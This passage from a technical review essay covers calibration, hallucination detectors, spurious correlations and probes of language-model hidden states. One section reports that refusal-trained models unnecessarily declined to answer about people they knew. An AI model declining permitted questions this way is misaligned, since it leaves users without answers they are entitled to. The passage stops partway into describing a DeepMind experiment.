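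Changing the population after training would test stability directly. Suppose a model was trained at ρ = 0.9 and then answered questions about people for whom ρ was 0.3. The answer predicted from the surname would be right 37% of the time. If the model still gave that answer with 0.91 confidence, its ECE would be 0.54, and nothing in its training text would have justified lower confidence. Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't include such a change, so it mainly provides evidence about strength.

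The choice of test data can also make a detector look better than it is. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced most of the leading detectors' success on the RAGTruth dataset to a spurious correlation in the data. When the researchers controlled for it, these detectors did no better than ordinary linear probes, and every method they tested was close to random on unfamiliar data. Detectors can evidently learn shortcuts too, so a good score at ρ = 0 doesn't prove that a detector responds to what a model has learned.

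### Teaching models to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to decline questions about things it hasn't learned. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding questions about unfamiliar people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They drew the unfamiliar names from the same distribution as the familiar ones, so that a model couldn't use the name alone to decide whether to answer. They measured how often a model answered correctly about 5,000 familiar people and how often it declined to answer about 5,000 unfamiliar ones.

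Both rates fell as ρ increased, and larger models did no better. The models in this comparison ranged from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show what would happen in commercial models, which are far larger. A model that had learned to decline questions about some attributes of unfamiliar people didn't decline questions about other attributes.

The models rarely gave a wrong answer about someone they had trained on. Their accuracy on these familiar people fell almost entirely because they unnecessarily declined to answer. This would be expected if familiar and unfamiliar people had come to produce nearly the same signal, because a model that learns to decline questions about unfamiliar people would then sometimes decline questions about familiar ones.

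Whether a model should decline to answer depends on how errors are scored. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer that is right with probability 0.91 then has an expected score of 0.91 − 0.09 × 9 = 0.10, so answering is slightly better than declining. The refusal training instead taught the models to decline for every unfamiliar person, however reliable the surname was.

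### The same trade-off in a theorem

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, giving more weight to similar points. In their setup, each point lies on a sphere and has the label +1 or −1. In a region covering roughly a fraction ρ of the sphere, location predicts the label, which is +1 with probability 0.99 in one half of the region and −1 with probability 0.99 in the other. Over the rest of the sphere, the two labels are equally likely at every point, so a model can only memorise them one at a time.

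The model outputs a number $f(x)$. Its sign is the predicted label, and its absolute value $|f(x)|$ serves as the confidence. A detector flags the output as a hallucination if $|f(x)|$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The detector should accept the training points, which stand for known facts, and reject new points. How well it does this depends on how the model learns.

If training penalises complicated solutions, the model learns the average label in each region. Its confidence approaches 0.98 in the predictable region (because 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98) and 0 elsewhere. The detector then wrongly rejects training points with coin-flip labels and wrongly accepts new points in the predictable region.

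If the kernel is extremely narrow, each training point affects only its immediate surroundings. The model memorises the training labels and outputs 0 for almost everything else. This makes detection trivial, but the model has learned nothing it can apply to new points.

The theorem in the main part of the paper covers a case in between, called benign overfitting. The model fits every training label exactly, including the random ones, and still predicts new points nearly as well as possible. As the amount of training data grows, its confidence on new points behaves as follows:

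$$|f(x)| \to \begin{cases} 0.98 & \text{in the predictable region,} \\ 0 & \text{in the coin-flip region.} \end{cases}$$

With any fixed threshold below 0.98, the detector correctly rejects new points in the coin-flip region but wrongly accepts those in the predictable region. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model that generalises well must pick up strong correlations and will be confident about facts it has never seen.

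The conclusion follows, but the confidence is also accurate, because an output of 0.98 corresponds to a 99% probability for the predicted label, and that label is right 99% of the time. As in the surname experiment, the detector counts as failing because it accepts unfamiliar cases, although nearly all the predictions about them are right. The theorem also leaves out thresholds between 0.98 and 1. Training points have a confidence of exactly 1, so with unlimited data a threshold of 0.99 would separate them from most new points. With a realistic amount of data, random variation would easily exceed the 0.02 gap.

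The step from kernels to language models is also uncertain. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain training conditions, and Wang and colleagues argue that the theorem therefore extends to transformers. But the theorem assumes a squared-error loss, whereas language models are trained with cross-entropy, have finite width, and change their internal features as they learn. When the researchers trained a small neural network on the same artificial data, detection did get worse as the predictable region grew. This supports the mechanism, but only on the data they designed the theorem for.

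### Questions about the real world

No one can set ρ in a commercial model's training data. For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues gave the short factual questions in SimpleQA to four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct). They ran each model ten times on every question and took the most common answer. They counted this answer as a hallucination if it disagreed with the reference answer, so "hallucination" here means an actual error.

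In place of ρ, they measured how often the things in the question and the things in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}.$$

If 100 articles mention one thing, 50 mention the other and 10 mention both, $J$ is 10/140, or about 0.07. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by $J$.

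In groups with a higher score, the models rated their own confidence higher on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave the same answer more consistently over the ten runs. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, perplexity, entropy, attention scores and probes all became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the score rose. In the group with the highest score, most of these measures were barely better than guessing.

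The evidence for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 is less direct, because the researchers used a commercial interface that let them measure only self-rated (verbal) confidence and consistency. Consistency over ten runs gives a rough estimate of the answer's probability, much as Nakkiran and colleagues' 50 runs did. The averages also appear to include both right and wrong answers, so confidence should have been higher in the groups with high scores if the models were more accurate there.

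The drop in detection is more informative because it concerns right and wrong answers within the same group. But even a calibrated model could show this drop, because AUROC depends on how widely confidence varies. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its AUROC is 0.83. If its confidence on another set of questions is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, its AUROC on that set is 0.69, although it is still perfectly calibrated. Showing that associations make models overconfident would require comparing confidence with accuracy in each group.

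### Association is not the same as spuriousness

A more basic limitation of the Wikipedia score is that a high value can mean either that the training text supported a true fact well or that it linked the subject to a tempting wrong answer. "Paris" and "France" appear together in many articles, and "France" is usually the right answer to a question about Paris, but not always. The group with the highest score contains both kinds of case.

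Wang and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a question about which society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

| Answer | Score with "computer scientist" | Score with "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
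| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer's much stronger association with the profession overrode the specific fact. That is plausible, but the association is hardly accidental. The ACM is a professional society for computing, so its connection with computer scientists is likely to last. The model seems to have used a decent heuristic where it needed a particular fact, much as Saynova and colleagues' models did when they guessed a citizenship from the sound of a name. If the model had recalled Adve's election, her profession should have made no difference to the answer.

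The Wikipedia score therefore measures the strength of an association. Measuring its stability would require checking whether it holds in different places, periods or kinds of text, as in Wald and colleagues' example of the two hospitals.

### Does co-occurrence cause the answer?

Confidence and co-occurrence could also rise together for another reason, such as both being higher for famous subjects. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how much co-occurrence itself affects a model's answers. The most direct method, retraining the model on altered text, was too expensive, so they drew a graph of the factors they thought mattered and adjusted for those that could influence both the co-occurrence and the answer.

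They studied 32 models, mostly versions of BERT, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. For each subject, such as Paris, they found the object that appeared most often in the same sentences in the training text, such as France. They matched it with the next most common object and compared how often the model chose each. If $H$ indicates whether an object is the subject's most common companion and $c$ is a range of co-occurrence counts, the adjusted probability that the model picks the object is

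$$P(\text{picked} \mid do(H)) = \sum_c P(\text{picked} \mid H, c)\,P(c).$$

The notation $do(H)$ means setting $H$ by intervention instead of observing it. The effect is the difference between this probability when the object is the most common companion and when it isn't.

The method also needs sentences whose meaning gives no reason to answer with the associated word. The researchers wrote 194 patterns that call for the same type of word but have a different meaning, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that completes this with "France" is relying on the association between the two names and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

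For BERT-base, the estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points. Across 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights, the effect averaged 17.8 points and varied little. Untrained models with random weights showed almost no effect, as they should. RoBERTa, which the researchers trained on the same text as BERT, had an effect of only 5.8 points. But it relied more than BERT-base on another association, between a sentence pattern and the words that usually complete it (16.6 points, compared with 12.4).

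The average combines very different results for different kinds of fact. In the 25 copies of BERT, the effect of the most common companion was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers, 2 points for places of birth and close to zero for occupations. The low figure for birthplaces is consistent with the surname experiment, because Elazar and colleagues counted how often a particular person appeared with a city, not how often people with similar names did.

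They also note that such a guess can be reasonable. If a model has never read where Enrico Fermi was born, his Italian name is a good reason to guess Rome. They regard the effects in their study as a sign of poor generalisation because the facts came from Wikipedia, which was in the training text. But as they acknowledge, a model doesn't necessarily retain everything it has trained on, so some of the answers may have been educated guesses.

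A common cause missing from the graph could bias these estimates. The study supports the claim that co-occurrence affects answers, which the SimpleQA results only suggest. But it doesn't show that models are confident in these answers, because it records which answer a model chose and not the probability the model assigned to it.

### Do better-calibrated models use more shortcuts?

Bihani and Rayz studied confidence and shortcuts together in five older classifiers. They report that the better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts.

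Their measure of a shortcut combines two tests. They first estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction by adding the text to a blank input in small steps and tracking how the model's output changes, and they keep the top three words. Then they check whether these are also among the 5% of words with the highest score for the predicted label:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

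Here $w$ is a word and $y$ is a label. The score is high for common words that make the label more likely. Because it depends only on frequencies, it also counts meaningful cues, such as "President" and "Minister" in world news.

They fine-tuned the models on eight tasks. Two of these, CoLA and TREC, had opposite results. In CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in TREC, it sorts questions by the kind of answer they need.

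| Model | CoLA: predictions with shortcuts | CoLA: ECE | TREC: predictions with shortcuts | TREC: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 51.3% | 0.16 | 93.6% | 0.05 |
| BART | 54.0% | 0.22 | 91.2% | 0.02 |
| BERT | 66.7% | 0.11 | 97.4% | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa | 54.1% | 0.22 | 95.2% | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa | 59.2% | 0.15 | 84.5% | 0.11 |

On CoLA, BERT used the most shortcuts and had the lowest ECE, as the claim predicts. On TREC, BERT again used the most shortcuts but had by far the highest ECE, while BART used fewer shortcuts and had the lowest ECE. All five models had the same ECE on the news task. Across the other seven tasks, including CoLA and TREC, a higher share of shortcuts went with a lower ECE on three and a higher ECE on four. With only five models per task, any of these patterns could be chance.

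Averages over all eight tasks don't support the claim either. Bihani and Rayz describe RoBERTa as using more shortcuts and being better calibrated than DeBERTa. RoBERTa does have a lower average ECE (0.17 versus 0.21), but its average share of shortcuts is also slightly lower (80% versus 83%).

Some of the ECE figures are also hard to believe. On SST-2, where a model decides whether a film review is favourable, DeBERTa has an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 95% but an ECE of 0.47. With two possible labels, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5. To reach an ECE of 0.47 with 95% accuracy, the model's confidence in its right answers would have to average less than 0.56, which would be very unusual for a classifier this accurate. More likely, the calculation used the probability of one fixed label instead of the chosen label. All four two-label tasks, including CoLA,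 have relatively high ECEs, so the best evidence for the claim may come from a measurement error.

The weaker claim, that a low ECE doesn't rule out shortcuts, still holds. On the news task, some shortcuts led to visible mistakes, such as classifying a story about relations between the United States and Venezuela as business instead of world news. On TREC, a model classified "What do bats eat?" as a request for a description. If such mistakes are rare in the test data, they barely affect the ECE.

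### When two cues never disagree in training

In the surname experiment, the cue had exceptions whenever ρ was below 1, so the training text gave some evidence of how reliable it was. The problem is harder when a spurious cue and a sound one always agree, like the ears and pupils in Budding's example of cats and dogs. Suppose a classifier learns to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Only testing it on English code or Spanish prose would show whether it relies on the language or the presence of code.

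Researchers ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and found that the fine-tuned classifier relied on the language. They then repeated the test on 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text. The experiments were informal, and AI agents did most of the work from the researchers' designs. The researchers think their overall account is about 80% likely to be right, but they expect at least one of their conclusions to be wrong.

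For each pair, they used the log-odds of the two labels to measure which feature the classifier followed when the two disagreed. A single number per feature, like a chess rating, predicted most of the outcomes. When they predicted each pair from the others, they identified the winning feature for 92% of pairs with fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% with linear probes. Conspicuous features, such as the language or digits in place of letters, usually won. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest features.

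When two cues that had gone together in training conflicted and one was clearly stronger, the log-odds typically favoured the stronger cue by 5 to 20. Log-odds of 5 correspond to a probability of 0.993. The training data contain no evidence about which cue is the right one, so a cautious classifier would give each label about 0.5. In one example, emotional tone and lying had gone together in training, and the test passage was unemotional but false in every sentence. The classifier assigned log-odds of 5.6, or a probability of 0.996, to the label for unemotional text.

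This experiment is closer to a test of stability than the surname experiment, because the relationship between the cues changes after training. The classifiers' confidence showed almost no sign of the change. Prominence in the text also determined which cue the classifiers followed, and a prominent cue is not necessarily sound. A feature's rating closely tracked how much it changed the model's average hidden state for the probes, but less closely for the fine-tuned classifiers.

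Adding counterexamples from a third combination to the training data helped. For the first pair, these could be English code labelled as code. In 69% of the pairs, the classifier then also handled the fourth combination correctly, without having trained on it. It mostly failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one, and mainly on features such as lying. With smaller additions, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also moved most fine-tuned classifiers towards it, but hardly affected probes that averaged the hidden states over the whole passage.

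## Do hidden states tell sound knowledge from spurious better than output probabilities do?

Since a calibrated model gives equally frequent cues the same probability, any sign of which one is sound has to be in its hidden states. In the surname experiment, Wang and colleagues' probes failed along with the output probabilities once the correlation was strong. In other experiments, probes have done better than output probabilities, at least on questions like those the probes were trained on.

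### Training a correctness probe

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) use a typical procedure in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*. For each layer, they train a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer will be correct, using the hidden state just before the model answers. They then test the probe on held-out questions. Layers between half and three quarters of the way through the network usually work best.

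A probe that passes this test uses something in the hidden states that correlates with correctness in that dataset, but it could be a spurious cue. As a made-up example, suppose half the questions are about famous people and half are about obscure people, and the model gets 90% of the first half right and 30% of the second. A probe that detects only whether the person is famous would have an AUROC of 0.81, but it would be no better than guessing at finding the model's mistakes about famous people.

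*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that real probes have a similar weakness. It separates false answers with no basis in what the model has stored from those based on a strong but misleading association, as when a model connected a computer scientist with the Association for Computing Machinery. In the second case, the model's internal processing resembles the recall of a true fact. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. If so, a probe would detect blind guesses but miss errors caused by spurious correlations.

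### Ranking answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to one question removes the advantage of recognising a famous subject. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build their definition of knowledge on this idea. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to question $q$, and let $S$ be any score for answers. The model's knowledge is the fraction of pairs that the score puts in the right order:

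$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\bigr].$$

Knowledge is measured by how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones for a single question, which is close to an AUROC within that question. The knowledge is external if the score uses only output probabilities and internal if it uses hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than any external one.

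The researchers tried three external scores: the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether an answer is right. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and an answer.

A probe might learn facts from its own training data and then seem to find them in the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept all subject and answer entities from the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, since the hidden states are unlikely to separate right from wrong answers when the model has no information about the question.

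They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored the candidate answers.

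| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

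The answer probability followed the association between "B58" and BMW, while the probe ranked both right answers first. But the probe scored even "Volvo" at only 0.08, and no answer reached 0.5, so a probe can rank answers well without its scores being usable as confidence levels.

The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores did for every model on every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

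This is good evidence that output probabilities leave out some of what the hidden states contain. The size of the gap is less certain, because the probe was trained on labelled answers to the same four types of question and the external scores were not. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess. This makes it less likely that a heuristic inflated the scores, but we can learn little from the experiment about cases where a surname suggests a plausible answer. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the experiment did not test stability.

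### More than one signal

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of 16 datasets, which covered trivia, science, common sense, mathematics and programming, and tested it on the other 15. The best probes for Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether the model's answers were correct 58% to 76% of the time on their own datasets, but most probes did little better than guessing on the others. The main exceptions were probes tested on similar data, which often worked from one set of mathematics problems to another or from one set of factual questions to another.

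Each probe's weights $w$ define a direction in the hidden states. The directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles (cosine similarities close to zero). Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model learns several types of uncertainty.

The angles between the probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A probe trained on limited data contains a lot of random variation, so two probes could use the same signal and still have a cosine near zero.

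The failure to transfer is harder to dismiss, though it has two possible explanations. The model may represent doubt about arithmetic and doubt about history separately, or each probe may have learned a cue that marks hard questions in its own dataset, such as long numbers in arithmetic. Either way, speaking of a single confidence signal in a model is misleading, because a probe is only known to work on the kind of question it was trained on.

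Larger models did not consistently have better signals. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the probes' accuracy and helped them transfer between datasets. Later training can therefore make correctness easier to detect from the hidden states, though some forms of it worsen the calibration of the output probabilities.

### The shape of the correctness signal

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the signal's geometry in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They mainly used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The models read a right and a wrong answer to each question rather than writing their own, and a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

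The researchers then trained classifiers on only the few directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with correctness. For every model, the classifiers did best with 2 to 8 directions. In GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.76 with 3 directions and 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions added mostly noise.

Within this small space, right and wrong answers form two clusters with similar shapes and different centres. A trained probe is therefore unnecessary. If $\mu_c$ is the average of the right answers and $\mu_i$ the average of the wrong ones, the confidence in an answer at point $x$ is

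$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}}{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|} + e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|}}.$$

An answer 1 unit from the centre of the right answers and 2 units from the centre of the wrong ones gets a confidence of 0.73. This distance-based rule had an AUROC within 0.02 of the probe's in the nine models where the researchers compared the two.

Cho and colleagues also looked for the signal in a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of features. It uses only a few features at a time, so that each might correspond to a recognisable concept. In an existing 24,576-feature autoencoder for GPT-2, no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%.

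The comparison suggests that the signal is spread over many features, but it favours the probe, which can combine every dimension of the hidden state. The autoencoder was also at a disadvantage because it covered a middle layer, and correctness was easiest to read at GPT-2's last layer. A probe that combined several autoencoder features might close much of the gap.

The features that did correlate with right answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts, while those that correlated with wrong answers responded to hedging and abstract language. A probe could therefore score well on TruthfulQA by detecting how the benchmark's writers tended to phrase right and wrong answers. The researchers ruled out some simpler cues. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and the probe still reached 0.93 on unfamiliar paraphrases. But a paraphrase of a specific answer is usually specific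 too, so the paraphrase result doesn't rule out specificity as a cue.

The hidden states had an advantage on questions where people often repeat a false answer, which are the closest these datasets come to a strong but unsound pattern. On TruthfulQA, which is made up of such questions, the probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the probability of "True". On three more ordinary datasets, the probability of "True" scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the distance rule.

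That result is not encouraging, because the probe had not found a general sign of falsehood. When Cho and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA probes to the three ordinary datasets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated answers, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98. An AUROC of 0.18 means the probe ranked a wrong answer above a right one 82% of the time. The probe had learned something associated with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other, which is how Wald and colleagues define a spurious correlation.

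Training on data from several environments, the remedy Wald and colleagues proposed, also helped here. When the researchers trained a probe on several datasets and tested it on a held-out one, the average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, but stayed at 0.50 for GPT-2. All the models that gained substantially were both larger and instruction-tuned, so it isn't clear which of the two matters.

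### Checking how the model reached its answer

Training on many datasets can find a stable signal, but it doesn't explain why the signal is stable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead start from an account of how the model solves a task. They compare three families of predictors of whether an answer is right:

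- output probabilities, averaged over the first tokens of the output or over the tokens that contain the answer;
- hidden features chosen without causal analysis, such as the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which a probe predicts correctness;
- hidden features tied to a causal variable, which is something the model computes on the way to its answer and on which the answer depends.

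In one of their tasks, for example, the causal variable is the position of the correct name. The model has to complete a prompt such as "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to" with the name that isn't repeated. It first works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copies the name from that position.

To find where the model stores it, the researchers use a refined form of activation patching that replaces only part of a hidden state. If $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the hidden states from two prompts, the new hidden state is

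$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}}.$$

The matrix $Q$ picks out a few directions in the base prompt's hidden state, and the rest of the state stays the same. The researchers train $Q$ until swapping the values along these directions changes the output as the causal account predicts. For example, swapping "first" for "second" should make the model give the other name.

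Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses these directions to check new answers. Suppose the model answers an unfamiliar prompt with the second name.

1. The researchers take the part of the hidden state that should encode "second".
2. They insert it into the model's run on a familiar prompt about Carla and David, for which the right answer is Carla.
3. If the inserted part encodes "second" in the usual way, the output changes to David.
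4. They repeat this with other familiar prompts and use the share of successful insertions as the score.

If the model reached its answer in some other way, the insertions tend to fail. The method doesn't need the right answer to the new prompt or any examples of mistakes.

The researchers also tried value probing, a method that needs fewer resources. They trained a classifier to read the variable's value, here "first" or "second", and used the probability of the more likely value as the confidence.

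### Scores on familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the predictors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks: finding the unrepeated name, judging whether a price lay within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter.

Each task had two changed versions of the prompt. The changes lowered the model's accuracy but were irrelevant to how the task should be solved, so a model with a sound method would have been unaffected. The experiment therefore tests stability more directly than a comparison between datasets does. For each task, the table gives the AUROC on familiar prompts and then on one changed version. The output probability is that of the first tokens.

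| Task | Change | Output probability | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Different currency sign | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| City's country | Example cities all in Suriname | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| MMLU | Extra option claiming the answer is A | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
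| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the output probability. Over all ten changed versions, that advantage disappeared, with averages of 0.71 for the probe and 0.72 for the output probability. When the researchers reworded the task about names, the probe scored 0.44, worse than guessing. Hidden states are evidently no more reliable than output probabilities after such changes if the probe is simply trained on whatever predicts correctness in familiar data.

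The probe's results depend on where it reads from. The same kind of probe averaged 0.78 on the changed prompts when it read from the location of the causal variable. Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on eight of the ten changed versions. Value probing was weaker but fairly steady, at 0.77 on familiar prompts and 0.75 on changed ones.

The difference is clearest in the task about cities. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country, and the researchers varied the country. The model was right 89% of the time with Vietnamese examples and 72% of the time with Surinamese ones. Output probability had an AUROC of 0.90 with the Vietnamese examples but only 0.69 with the Surinamese ones, while counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.93 with both.

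The output probability scored slightly higher than the causal approach on familiar MMLU questions. Those questions range from law to algebra, and the known mechanism covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out which option is right.

### What the mechanism adds, and what it costs

In the film review example, "awesome" and the exclamation mark each gave a confidence of 0.9. Suppose researchers knew that the model normally judges a review by first computing its sentiment, and that the exclamation mark affects the output by a separate route. They could take the sentiment variable from a review that the model had called favourable because of the mark, and insert it as the model processed other reviews. The output wouldn't reliably become "favourable", which would show that the original prediction hadn't come from the sentiment. The two routes differ even before the model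 sees the airline complaints, but the output probability can't distinguish them.

Counterfactual simulation can detect a spurious cue only if the cue bypasses the variable the answer should depend on, because the method checks whether the answer came from that variable, not whether the variable has the right value. If exclamation marks changed the sentiment variable itself, the insertions would succeed and the method would miss the error. The same would happen if a misleading association led the model to retrieve the wrong country for a city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests that such errors are common. Saynova and colleagues' results are more hopeful. When a model guessed a citizenship from the sound of a name, restoring the middle-layer lookup made little difference, which suggests that the guess did not depend on that lookup.

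Even representations that strongly influence the answer can be poor predictors of whether it is right. Huang and colleagues found some of these in early layers, and they think the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

The method also takes a lot of work and computation. Someone first has to propose a causal account of the task, and Huang and colleagues used accounts from earlier research. They then searched over layers, tokens and numbers of directions, training on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. The search relies on the variable occupying a linear part of the hidden state, which isn't always the case. Checking one answer against $K$ familiar prompts takes about $K$ times as much computation as reading its probability. For this reason, the researchers didn't run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model. Value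 probing avoids the repeated runs but still requires someone to find the variable.

The researchers therefore judge whether a mechanism is sound, by choosing the causal account and checking it on correct answers. Their results don't show that the model itself represents some patterns as more stable than others. None of the five tasks contained a known spurious correlation like the surname table, so the experiments didn't test whether counterfactual simulation would detect an answer that came from one.

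## Is internal confidence a cause of behaviour or only a correlate?

Researchers can test whether a model's internal confidence affects its behaviour by changing the model's hidden states. A probe alone can't show this. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of intervention to find out where an answer had come from.

### Three causal claims

People who call confidence causal may mean any of three things, and each needs a different experiment.

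| Claim | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness raises confidence | Whether a pattern rests on something that makes it true | How often the pattern holds in training | Higher confidence in the sounder pattern |
| Confidence drives behaviour | The confidence signal in the hidden states | The question | The model answers, hedges or abstains more or less often |
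| The mechanism behind an answer affects confidence | Whether the model recalls the answer or guesses it from a cue | The answer | Different confidence in the same answer |

Researchers have mostly tested whether confidence drives behaviour. A positive result leaves open whether confidence tracks soundness, because the experiment starts with an existing confidence signal. That signal could control whether the model answers even if it were just as high for a birthplace guessed from a surname as for one the model remembered.

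### An experiment that changes frequency

To show that soundness raises confidence, an experimenter has to hold frequency in the training data fixed. Krestnikov did this for true and false arithmetic by using matched corpora, while the studies of generics controlled only for prevalence in the world. A more recent fine-tuning experiment provides causal evidence about frequency rather than soundness.

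*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies how learners come to reject sentences such as "She donated the library the books". Nobody tells children that this is wrong, and "She gave the library the books" is fine. According to one theory, statistical preemption, people learn to avoid the sentence because they keep hearing "She donated the books to the library" where it could have appeared. According to a rival theory, entrenchment, hearing "donate" often in any construction is enough.

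For each verb, the researchers compared the average surprisal per word of the conventional and unconventional forms. In LLaMA-2 7B, the unconventional form averaged 2.41 bits more surprisal per word for strongly preempted verbs, which makes a typical word about five times less probable. For verbs that take both forms freely, the difference was 0.33 bits. Across 80 verbs, the differences correlated with people's judgements at 0.79.

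Guo and colleagues then compared two groups of 20 verbs with similar overall frequencies. In one group, a single alternative form accounted for at least 60% of a verb's uses. In the other, no form accounted for more than 45%, or the verb had no close alternative. The difference in surprisal was 2.36 bits in the first group and 0.91 in the second, which supports preemption over entrenchment. They also fine-tuned models on text in which they had changed how often the competing forms appeared, and the models' preferences shifted in the predicted direction. They repeated this experiment with five random seeds and added a control that changed the frequencies in the opposite direction.

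The experiment shows that frequency affects the probability a model assigns, so it tests the strength of what the model has learned, not its soundness. Matching the verbs on overall frequency doesn't change that, because the groups still differ in how often a verb takes each form, and the probabilities that minimise cross-entropy depend on that difference. Strength and soundness are also hard to separate in grammar. A form is conventional largely because people use it, so its frequency is a big part of what makes the rule true.

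### Answering or abstaining

The most direct evidence that confidence drives behaviour comes from Google DeepMind. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each. The experiment had four phases:

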